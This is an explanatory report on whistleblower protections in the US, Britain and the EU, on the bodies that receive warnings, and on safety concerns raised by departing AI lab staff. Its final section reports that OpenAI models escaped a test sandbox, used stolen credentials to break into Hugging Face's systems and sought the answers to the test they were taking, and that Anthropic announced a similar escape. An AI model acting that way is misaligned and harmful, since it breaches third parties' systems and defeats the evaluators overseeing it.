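The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, protects people who report fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The procedure resembles Anna's and uses the same contributing-factor test. Employees have 180 days to file a complaint, according to vLex's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under Section 806*. They can move the case to federal court after 180 days instead of a year. In 2024 the Supreme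 Court ruled in Murray v. UBS that they don't have to prove the employer meant to retaliate, which would often require evidence of a manager's private thoughts.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets some whistleblowers go straight to court and claim double back pay. But in 2018 the Supreme Court limited this protection to people who had already reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An analyst who is fired after telling only her manager about a fraud has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley. The rule encourages employees to go to the government first, although companies generally say they would prefer to hear about problems themselves.

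The False Claims Act also provides double back pay. If Anna had earned $150,000 a year and spent two years out of work, she could claim $300,000 in lost wages under section 211 and $600,000 under the False Claims Act, less anything she earned elsewhere. None of these laws clearly compensates her for unvested shares. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts have not settled whether employees can recover this equity, which matters most to senior staff.

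The False Claims Act protects only efforts to stop fraud on the government, so it can leave out people who report danger. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in September 2020 at Ventavia, which ran three sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. According to the Fifth Circuit's *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.* (2026), she repeatedly told her supervisors about breaches of the trial's procedures and recommended pausing enrolment. Ventavia fired her on the day she contacted the FDA, saying she was not a "good fit".

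A district court dismissed Jackson's retaliation claim before trial, finding that she had not adequately alleged that she did anything the Act protects or that Ventavia knew of it. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 2026. Reporting to the FDA on how a company runs a clinical trial does not necessarily count as reporting fraud against the government. Section 211 would suit a case like hers better because it directly protects reports of safety violations, and suspicious timing can be enough to open an investigation. However, it covers only nuclear work.

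Ordinary workplace safety law gives insiders much weaker protection. Someone who reports a dangerous machine under the Occupational Safety and Health Act has 30 days to file a retaliation complaint and cannot sue in federal court on their own. OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2019) lists the Act's test as "but for", meaning that the employer would not have acted without the report. A truck driver who refuses to break road safety rules has 180 days and needs to show only that the refusal was a contributing factor in the employer's decision. The difference has more to do with when Congress wrote each law than with how deadly each hazard could be.

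### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 covers workers in almost every industry. To qualify, a worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety. The danger need not be illegal, so an engineer who thought a lawful reactor design was unsafe could qualify.

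The Act sets stricter conditions for telling a regulator than for telling the employer, and the strictest for going to a newspaper. A worker who tells the employer needs only the reasonable belief. To tell an official regulator, the worker must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. Going to a newspaper normally also requires that the worker is not acting for personal gain, that the disclosure is reasonable in the circumstances, and that there is a good reason for going public, such as an earlier report that the employer ignored. The conditions are looser for exceptionally serious failures.

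British employees have a harder task than Anna on one point, because an unfair dismissal claim under the Act succeeds only if the disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal, not a minor one. But compensation has no upper limit, and a tribunal can order the employer to keep paying an employee with a strong case until the hearing.

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 goes further than either country on proof. If a person reports a breach and then suffers harm at work, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had a proper justification. The directive covers contractors, job applicants, shareholders, former workers and colleagues who help with a report. Companies with at least 50 workers must set up an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and explain within three months what they have done about it.

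Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, people may report straight to an outside authority. They may also go public if nobody acted on an earlier report in time, or if they have good reason to believe there is an imminent danger to the public. But the directive covers only breaches of EU law in certain fields, including product safety, transport safety and nuclear safety. It counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, which helps insiders when a company exploits a loophole, but not when no rule exists. Member states can extend these protections in their own laws.

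Many governments missed the December 2021 deadline to carry out the EU's Whistleblower Directive. In March 2025, the European Court of Justice ordered five of them to pay penalties, including €34 million from Germany.

### Limits on silencing contracts

A ban on retaliation does little for someone who has already left and fears a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement. SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

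The SEC doesn't have to prove that a contract silenced anyone. In its first such case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no employee whom the warning had silenced. In 2023 the hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid $10 million because it had required departing employees who wanted their deferred pay to confirm that they had not complained to any government agency.

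That case shows why the rule matters to departing insiders, who may be asked to sign such a document when a large sum depends on it. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, but it protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. A company could comply with it and still discourage an engineer from telling another agency about a cracked pipe. The NRC forbids the companies it licenses from imposing similar restrictions, and a federal appeals court considered one in 1996. Connecticut Light and Power, part of the group that ran Millstone, had offered a former worker a settlement that would have restricted what he could tell regulators. The court held that section 211 covered him even though he had left, and that the offer itself was unlawful.

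A company can also sue over trade secrets, even without a contract. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also allows people to include trade secrets in court documents filed under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that omits it can still sue for ordinary losses, but cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from the employee in a federal trade-secret case.

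If the immunity had existed in 1994, it might have helped Jeffrey Wigand describe Brown & Williamson's tobacco blends to the FDA. But the company could still have argued that nobody suspected a violation, because the agency had not yet claimed authority over cigarettes. The immunity would not have protected his television interview.

### How rewards work

A person who brings a qui tam suit under the False Claims Act is called a relator. The Eleventh Circuit's *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026) explains the procedure. The relator files the complaint under seal, so that the accused company doesn't see it. The government has at least 60 days to investigate, a period courts often extend, and can then take over the case or let the relator continue alone. A company that loses pays three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each violation, and the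 relator receives up to 30% of the proceeds.

Suppose a drug maker's fraud costs the government $10 million. Tripled damages would be $30 million, before penalties. If the government takes over the case, the relator typically gets 15–25% of that, or $4.5–7.5 million. A relator who has to carry the case alone gets 25–30%, because the work and the risk are greater.

The government can also end the suit against the relator's wishes, even if it declined to join. That happened to Jackson, who had sued Pfizer, Ventavia and another contractor over the vaccine trial. The government argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden the FDA with demands for documents. The appeals court accepted this in the same November 2026 ruling. A relator whose evidence embarrasses both the company and the government therefore depends on the goodwill of a government with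 its own stake in the case.

Since 2010 the SEC has run a simpler programme, in which informants don't have to sue anyone. An informant whose tip leads to penalties above $1 million can receive 10–30% of the money collected. The agency awarded nearly $600 million in the 2023 fiscal year, its record at the time. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, reported that awards in the year ending in September 2026 were more than double those of the previous year.

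But the money available for future awards may shrink. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions that year and obtained about $1.1 billion, continuing a decline, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Even if informants had prompted every case and the SEC collected all the money, awards at 30% would total $330 million. Awards usually come long after the tip, so a year of generous payments reflects past enforcement more than the prospects of someone deciding whether to report now.

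### Do rewards encourage false reports?

Critics fear that rewards attract people with weak or invented claims. Some people do send worthless tips. The SEC received more than 24,000 whistleblower tips in the 2024 fiscal year, but two people sent over 14,000 of them. An agency can fairly easily set aside tips from a sender it recognizes, and the SEC can ban people who repeatedly file frivolous claims for awards. A few hundred plausible but mistaken tips from different people would take longer to review.

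The evidence from the False Claims Act is more reassuring. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that larger rewards led to more lawsuits, and that the government spent longer investigating those suits, joined a larger share of them and settled a larger share. If the money had mainly attracted opportunists, the average suit should have become weaker. These findings agree with what Dyck and colleagues found about fraud at large companies.

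These results may depend on how the programmes pay. The SEC and False Claims Act programmes pay whistleblowers only after the government has recovered money, so a false report earns nothing. A programme that paid for warnings about future accidents would need another way to judge whether they were accurate.

### Do rewards displace conscience?

Another objection is that people who would have reported a danger out of duty may hesitate if they could be paid for it, because colleagues might think they did it for the money. Legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel tested this in experimental surveys that asked more than 2,000 US employees how people would respond to misconduct under different rules. Rewards sometimes made people less willing to report, mainly when the misconduct already offended them strongly. A large enough reward made people more willing to report misconduct that did not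 strongly offend them.

The participants only said what they would do, and nobody risked a job. But the result suggests that rewards should matter less for lethal hazards, which offend most people, than for accounting fraud. It also suggests that a small reward may be worse than none, since it can undermine the moral motive for reporting without making up for a lost career.

Beri and Baker found that financial incentives played some part in 27% of their thirty whistleblower cases, even though rewards were rarely available. Nearly all of the whistleblowers also seemed to have moral motives, so some must have had both, which doesn't suggest that money usually displaces conscience. Beri and Baker recommend paying informants a share similar to the SEC's. Their sample can't show how many people stayed silent because a reward made reporting look greedy, so Feldman and Lobel's surveys are better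 evidence on that question, even though they are hypothetical.

Money may also make up for harm that the other protections don't repair. A pharmaceutical manager who can never work in the industry again gains little from an order for two years' back pay.

### The constitutional challenge to qui tam suits

Defendants have recently argued that qui tam suits are unconstitutional. The US Constitution gives executive power to the President, who must see that the laws are carried out and who appoints federal officers. Defendants say relators enforce federal law in court without having been appointed. In 2024 a district judge in Florida accepted this argument and dismissed a suit by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor who had accused her employer and others of reporting false diagnoses to Medicare, the public insurance programme.

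The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on 1 September 2026. The judges found that a relator is not a federal officer because an officer must hold a continuing position. A relator's role lasts for one case, brings a single payment if the case succeeds and belongs to the person who filed the case. The court compared a relator with a surgeon whom the government paid per examination to assess pension applicants. The Supreme Court had ruled in the nineteenth century that the surgeon was not an officer.

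The Eleventh Circuit left undecided two arguments about whether the President has enough control over relators, and sent both back to the district court. Defendants have also raised them before the appeals courts in Philadelphia and New Orleans. The Philadelphia court has referred its case to mediation, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. In 2023 three Supreme Court justices saw "substantial arguments" against relators' suits, but in May 2026 the Court declined to hear a case on the question.

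For now, qui tam suits are lawful throughout the United States, and the Justice Department is defending them. The outcome of Jackson's suit helps that defence. The government can dismiss a relator's case, which is a good answer to the claim that relators act outside its control but also makes the suits less dependable for insiders.

### Confidentiality and anonymity

An employer can't retaliate against someone it can't identify, so secrecy could in principle prevent the harm that the other laws try to repair. The SEC accepts anonymous tips, and anonymous informants can claim an award if they work through a lawyer, but they must reveal their identity to the agency before it pays. The EU directive forbids anyone who handles a report from disclosing the informant's identity without consent, with limited exceptions for investigations and court cases. It lets each country decide whether authorities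 must accept anonymous reports.

Other laws offer secrecy only for a time or not at all. The court eventually lifts the seal on a qui tam suit, and the relator's name normally becomes public with the complaint. Under section 211, OSHA sends the employer a copy of the complaint at the outset, because a company cannot respond without knowing whom it is accused of punishing. The person who complains cannot ask for confidentiality, though witnesses who help the investigation can.

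Secrecy also fails if few people knew the information. If only three engineers saw the pump's test result, the company can guess who reported it. An official may also break the rules, as when Japan's nuclear regulator gave Kei Sugaoka's name to Tokyo Electric. An insider who loses anonymity has to rely on the ban on retaliation.

### What the laws leave out

The protections differ most in how they treat people who have left, statements to the public and dangers that break no law.

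| Law | Former employees | Statements to the press | Lawful but dangerous conduct | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 211 (nuclear) | Yes | Uncertain | Mostly no | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dodd-Frank | Yes for rewards, less clear for retaliation | No | No | Yes |
| False Claims Act | Yes for rewards, disputed for retaliation | No | No | Yes |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Yes | No | No | No |
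| Trade-secret immunity | Yes | No | No | No |
| British 1998 Act | Yes | Under conditions | Yes | No |
| EU directive | Yes | Under conditions | Only if it defeats a rule's purpose | No |

Most of the American laws cover former employees in some way, but there are gaps. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the False Claims Act forbids retaliation that begins after a person leaves a job. One court ruled in 2018 that it doesn't, but another ruled in 2021 that it does, in the case of a doctor who said his former hospital had blacklisted him.

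Going to the press is riskier. Boeing fired two auditors who told a Seattle newspaper about weak financial controls. In 2011 an appeals court held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them, because the Act covers reports only to certain recipients, and journalists are not among them. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects testimony to Congress about existing or proposed nuclear law. An engineer who thinks a reactor that complies with the law is dangerous therefore has more protection when testifying on a nuclear bill than when speaking to a reporter.

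Some American laws protect insiders who report dangers even when no law has been broken. Federal employees, for example, can report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to save on hotel bills by removing marshals from some long flights, despite a warning about hijackings. The government fired him after learning that he was the source. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the law could protect him, even though he had gone to the press, because an agency regulation, not a statute, had forbidden the disclosure.

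A similar law covers employees of companies with federal contracts or grants. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" separately from reports of illegality, as the Fifth Circuit (2026) noted in a March ruling. But to be protected, employees must report to certain people, such as a member of Congress, an inspector general or a responsible manager, so a newspaper interview would not count. Employees of companies that do no government work may have no equivalent federal protection.

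### How often claims succeed

Few employees won cases under Sarbanes-Oxley in its early years, although its protections had looked generous. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly examined the decisions from the Act's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that OSHA decided and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative law judge. He blamed officials partly for reading the Act narrowly and partly for misapplying the rules on proof, which should have favoured the employee.

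By 2010 the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Gitau and colleagues take this figure from Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who had written the whistleblower provision. Many of the employees whose cases were dismissed worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Officials had decided that the Act covered only the parent, so an accountant at a subsidiary could lose her case regardless of what she had found in the books. Congress extended the protection to employees of subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court extended it to contractors' employees in 2014.

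These figures probably make the law look weaker than it was. Employers have the most reason to settle strong claims before a decision, so weak claims are overrepresented among the decided cases. Some employees also complain of retaliation when their employer had a good reason to dismiss them. Both figures predate the 2010 amendments, so they are a poor guide to an employee's chances today. But settlements and weak claims do not explain why officials excluded whole groups of employees whom the Act's sponsors had meant to protect.

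A law can also work without many victories in court if employers obey it. The best evidence is that injuries fell after states banned retaliatory firing. Successful claims matter partly because they give employers a reason to obey. A company that knew OSHA upheld fewer than 4% of complaints had little to fear from firing someone, and its other employees could also find out how rarely complaints succeeded.

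## Which institutions can receive and check a warning?

A ban on retaliation could give an engineer like Anna her job back, but somebody else has to test the pump she reported.

An institution that receives a warning must be able to keep the source's name from anyone who might retaliate, understand the technical claim, demand documents that the insider could not copy, and decide on a remedy, such as a repair or a shutdown. It should also tell the source what it found, because the source may spot a mistake and people who hear nothing may decide that reporting is pointless.

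The table gives a rough judgement of six kinds of receiver.

| Receiver | Protects the source | Understands the claim | Can demand documents | Can order a remedy | Reports back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company hotline | Only if managers cooperate | Yes | The company's own | Yes, if managers agree | Sometimes |
| Regulator | Usually | Yes, in its own field | Yes | Yes, if a rule applies | Varies |
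| Legislative committee | Not in public hearings | With outside help | Yes | Only by changing the law | In public |
| Court | Rarely for long | Through expert witnesses | Yes | Yes, after years | In its ruling |
| Journalist | Often | Varies | No | No | By publishing |
| Support organisation | Usually | Law more than technology | No | No | Yes |

Institutions that receive warnings can make up for one another's weaknesses. A congressional subcommittee obtained the cigarette makers' animal studies, though it could not regulate cigarettes itself. Time magazine could not inspect Millstone's fuel pool, but its cover story put pressure on the agency that could. Support organisations and lawyers cannot test a claim, but they can help an insider choose where to send a warning and remove identifying details from the report.

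### The nuclear regulator's allegation programme

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handles outside warnings through a fixed procedure, which NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024) sets out:

1. A worker tells any NRC employee, who should pass the report to an allegation coordinator within five days.
2. Normally within 30 days, the coordinator sends the worker a letter restating the concern and convenes a review board of at least three people, led by a senior manager.
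3. The board judges how serious the danger is. It can order an inspection, a technical review or an investigation of deliberate wrongdoing, or ask the company for a written evaluation.
4. The agency sends the worker its conclusions. For simple concerns it aims to finish within six months, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations*.

Asking the company is the riskiest of these options for the worker. The NRC favours it where possible because the company has the equipment, the records and the main responsibility for safety. But staff generally avoid it if the details would identify the worker, if advance notice could spoil an investigation, or if the letter would go to the accused managers. Japanese officials did not take these precautions with Kei Sugaoka's letter.

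The NRC sets these precautions aside when a danger is urgent and normally tells the company at once, even if that may expose the worker. This is hard on the worker, but the agency could hardly leave a reactor in a dangerous state to protect someone's identity. Like OSHA, it also discloses the worker's name whenever it investigates a complaint of retaliation.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission received 261 allegations in 2024, compared with 268 the year before, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. It substantiated 18% of the concerns about reactors and 39% of those about other users of nuclear material, such as fuel factories and hospitals, though some cases were still open. The five-year averages were about 22% and 47%. Unsubstantiated concerns are not necessarily false, since some contain too little detail to check.

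Retaliation complaints fared worse. By the end of April 2025, the agency had upheld none of the complaints it received in 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open.

The NRC also counts allegations to find plants where employees are afraid to speak to their managers. At the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, allegations from people on site rose from four in 2023 to 20 in 2024, when the median plant had three. In June 2024 inspectors interviewed 12 people from four departments and concluded that they felt free to raise concerns, though most were hesitant to use the company's own programme for raising them. A separate team found a problem that the 12 interviews had not revealed. It interviewed about 75 people in a fifth department, operations, and found that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns up their chain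 of command.

A rise in allegations doesn't always mean something is wrong. Reports from Quad Cities, a plant in Illinois, rose from three to 11 in the same year, but inspectors who spoke to 179 people there judged the working environment adequate. A fall is just as hard to interpret. According to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, outside sources made only three allegations about Saint Lucie in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026. Employees may have regained confidence in their managers or given up on the NRC. The first is more likely, because inspectors who returned in March 2025 found no new problems.

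### When the regulator's own staff disagree

Robert Pollard resigned from the NRC because he thought it was licensing unsafe reactors. An NRC engineer with similar doubts now has two formal ways to object. While the agency is preparing a decision, an employee who helps write or review a document for it can file a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has taken a position, an employee can submit a "differing professional opinion". Staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or fewer, although the agency makes thousands of decisions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Most disagreements may be resolved in ordinary conversation, but the low number could also mean that people are reluctant to object formally.

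In March 2026 the NRC shortened both procedures. Non-concurrences had taken 59 working days, and the new target is 11–15. The target for differing professional opinions fell from 135 working days, which the agency did not always meet, to 11–21. Staff now rank each objection by its importance to safety, and its reviewers work on nothing else until they finish. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said that many past disputes had little bearing on safety and that thoroughness would not suffer.

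A faster answer helps a dissenter if it arrives before the reactor starts up. Two trials of the new procedure took an average of 7.5 working days, but both were non-concurrences, so they are weak evidence of how well the NRC can re-examine a position it has already adopted. The NRC will also decline to spend resources on an issue it has addressed before, which saves time when an objection repeats an old one. But it gave Pollard much the same answer in 1976, when he was disputing whether it had judged the old issues correctly.

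### Aviation's neutral receiver

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report near misses. Many distrusted the offer because the FAA could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA therefore began to receive the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA had expertise in aviation but no power to punish anyone.

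A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what happened. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may call the reporter to clear up details. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA and others who can correct it, without naming the source. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing. They remove other identifying details before adding the account to a public database.

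The FAA will generally not fine pilots or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they reported it to NASA within ten days and have no recent violations. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached.

This design works well for honest mistakes that many crews could make, because the lesson is still useful without the names. It would have done much less for Ed Pierson, whose warning was about one Boeing factory and would have been lost without the details that identified it. NASA also cannot demand a company's records or order a repair. Once it has returned the reporter's name, nobody can ask the reporter further questions.

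### Sorting tips at the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the 2025 fiscal year, roughly a hundred times the number of allegations the NRC receives in a year. About 12,000 of the tips came from two people who had also submitted a large number the year before, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Excluding those two people's tips, the total still rose from about 11,000 the year before to about 15,000.

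The SEC's Office of Market Intelligence, not its whistleblower office, sorts these tips, along with complaints from ordinary investors and referrals from other bodies. At least two attorneys evaluate each item and send the specific, credible and timely ones for further work, according to National Law Review. The whistleblower office answers callers' questions and spends much of its time judging claims for rewards. When a case is large enough for a reward, the office posts a notice, and informants have 90 days to claim.

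The sorting office had 22 attorneys in April 2024, plus two on temporary assignment, as the SEC (2024) told Senator Grassley. In the 2025 fiscal year the agency received 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds, as National Law Review reported. If staffing stayed the same and two attorneys read every item, each attorney would have had to read

2 × 53,753 ÷ 24 ≈ 4,480 items a year,

or about 18 every working day. Repetitive messages take little time, but a complicated fraud may take hours to understand, and an attorney with 17 other items to read could easily miss it. Beri and Baker note that many people consider the SEC's sorting severely understaffed. They argue that mistakes in either direction do damage. If an agency punishes companies over false tips, obeying the law protects them less, and if it ignores true tips, insiders have less reason to send any.

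The SEC keeps its investigations confidential, so people who send it tips should not expect updates. The NRC tells each identifiable worker what it concluded, which is much easier with a few hundred cases a year. The SEC's silence is harder for informants to interpret now that the agency brings fewer cases. Its enforcement actions fell nearly 22% to 456 in fiscal year 2025, according to Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul*.

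### Do company hotlines work?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires listed US companies to have an internal system for reporting accounting problems. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 such companies. Most concerned personnel matters:

| Subject | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Personnel issues, such as harassment | 54.9% |
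| Business integrity, such as bribery | 15.7% |
| Misuse of company assets | 11.8% |
| Workplace safety | 8.1% |
| Accounting and finance | 0.7% |
| Unclassified | 8.7% |

Stubben and Welch found that more reports were associated with fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits, even though a manager might take a large number of reports as a sign of a badly run company. In a CLS Blue Sky Blog post on an earlier version of the study, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), they reported that a company whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

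The companies that used their hotlines most may have faced fewer lawsuits because managers heard about problems early and fixed them. But these companies also tended to be more profitable and better governed, so they might have faced fewer lawsuits anyway. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure. They could not read the text of the reports, so they could not check whether a particular complaint led to a repair. Their data came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotlines and has an interest in the result, although the researchers were university academics and an independent journal published the work.

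Fewer lawsuits do not prove that people were safer, either. A company that used its hotline to find complainants and buy their silence might also avoid lawsuits. The 2018 version found no link between hotline use and reports to regulators, which fits both a company that solves problems and one where those two effects cancel out. Only 8.1% of the reports concerned workplace safety, and even those would mostly involve hazards to staff, so the study is weak evidence about how hotlines handle warnings about a dangerous product.

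### Inside or outside first?

The best argument for reporting internally is speed. A plant manager can stop a faulty pump within minutes, while a regulator may need weeks to decide who should look at it. The manager also knows whether another team has already repaired it. For these reasons the NRC encourages nuclear workers to tell their employer first, though they may go to the agency at any time. The SEC doesn't require internal reports but may pay a larger reward to someone who reported internally.

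One objection to internal reporting is that it also shows managers whom to silence and what to hide, as some of the drug company insiders discovered. Managers can then alter records before an inspector asks for them. Internal reporting can also waste months, as it did when Pierson warned Boeing.

At least 83% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample eventually reported outside their organizations, which suggests that internal channels often failed those who had tried them first. The figure does not measure how often internal channels fail in general, because whistleblowers seldom become famous when a company quietly fixes the fault they reported.

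Whether a worker should report a danger internally first depends largely on what managers already know. If they have probably missed the fault, telling them first is usually quickest. If they ordered the dangerous practice or have already rejected a warning about it, another internal report gives them more notice of the complaint but little new information. The NRC avoids sending allegations to the managers accused in them for much the same reason. Employees often cannot tell which situation they are in, so a rule requiring everyone to report internally first would do the most harm in the worst-run companies.

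An outside channel may also make the internal one work better, because managers who know an employee can go to the regulator have a reason to act first. Companies themselves reported 48% of the wrongdoing concerns that entered the NRC's allegation programme in 2024. Some may have acted out of conscience, but a company also has less to gain from keeping quiet if it expects the regulator to find out anyway.

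## What have people leaving AI labs warned about, and what followed?

A worker at an American nuclear plant can take a concern to an agency with inspectors, a fixed procedure and the power to shut the reactor down. No US agency has comparable powers over the companies that train the most capable AI systems. Employees who left those companies with safety concerns have therefore mostly addressed the public, often in social media posts.

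### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, resigned in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wanted him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and refusing put at risk nearly $2 million of vested equity, which he said was about 85% of his family's net worth. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he refused and that the company backed down after press coverage.

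No other departing AI employee has had an effect that is so easy to trace. Few people outside OpenAI knew about the terms beforehand, reporters could read the contract, and the company had no other obvious reason to drop the terms at the time. But the change applied only to OpenAI's own contracts and did not affect how anyone tested a model.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that whistleblower laws were little help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

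- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last is the hardest for a company to accept, because the company would have to trust an employee's judgement that the other channels had failed. The signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should use it first.

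A month later The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, alleging that the company's agreements made employees give up whistleblower rewards and ask permission before telling federal authorities what they knew. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The SEC already had a rule against contracts of this kind, so it could check the agreements against that rule without relying on anyone's opinion about AI. Outsiders could not tell whether the agency was pursuing the matter.

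Other people left OpenAI that spring with complaints about its priorities. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, suggested that the company was dividing the teams that raised concerns, Fortune (2024) reported. Kokotajlo estimated that by August only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He told Fortune that those who left had not coordinated and were "sort of individually giving up". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later explained the departures by saying that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Both explanations could be true, and neither shows that OpenAI had released anything dangerous.

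### From Steven Adler to Zoë Hitzig

Steven Adler, who had led safety research for OpenAI's product launches, announced in January 2025 that he had left the company after four years. He called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". According to *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025), he argued that no lab had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably follow human goals and values. He also argued that competition would pressure even a careful lab to speed up, because its rivals could cut corners. Adler called for "real safety regs", but he did not describe a hidden hazard that an inspector could have looked for.

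Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes how two more researchers resigned in the same week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, posted a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI. He also wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", but did not identify a particular decision he thought unsafe.

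Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over advertising in ChatGPT and explained why in The New York Times. OpenAI had promised to label adverts and to keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers. She expected the company to break those promises eventually, because advertising gave it "strong incentives to override its own rules". She warned of a much smaller danger than Sharma did, but anyone can check later whether she was right. Tech Brew also counted two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI among the week's departures, but their farewells were friendly and neither gave a warning.

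The same week, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in early January. She had opposed a planned mode for adult conversations in ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI said that it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she raised. She denies discriminating against anyone. Sayidali and colleagues stress that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections. The timing is a reason to investigate but does not settle the matter, because an employee who is right about a product can still mistreat a colleague, and an employer can use a genuine complaint as a pretext. No court or agency has published a finding on the dispute.

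### The July statement

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had just released, and a stronger research prototype had escaped from an isolated test environment. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion, and reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic also announced a similar escape, and the two companies' announcements came about a week apart.

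On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They worried most about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of slowing down rather than an immediate pause.

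The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who have too much authority to be whistleblowers in the usual sense. They defend not acting themselves by arguing that a company acting alone would only lose ground to less cautious rivals. That may be true of slowing the whole industry, but it is a weaker excuse for a fault in a company's own test environment.

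### Jacob Coxon

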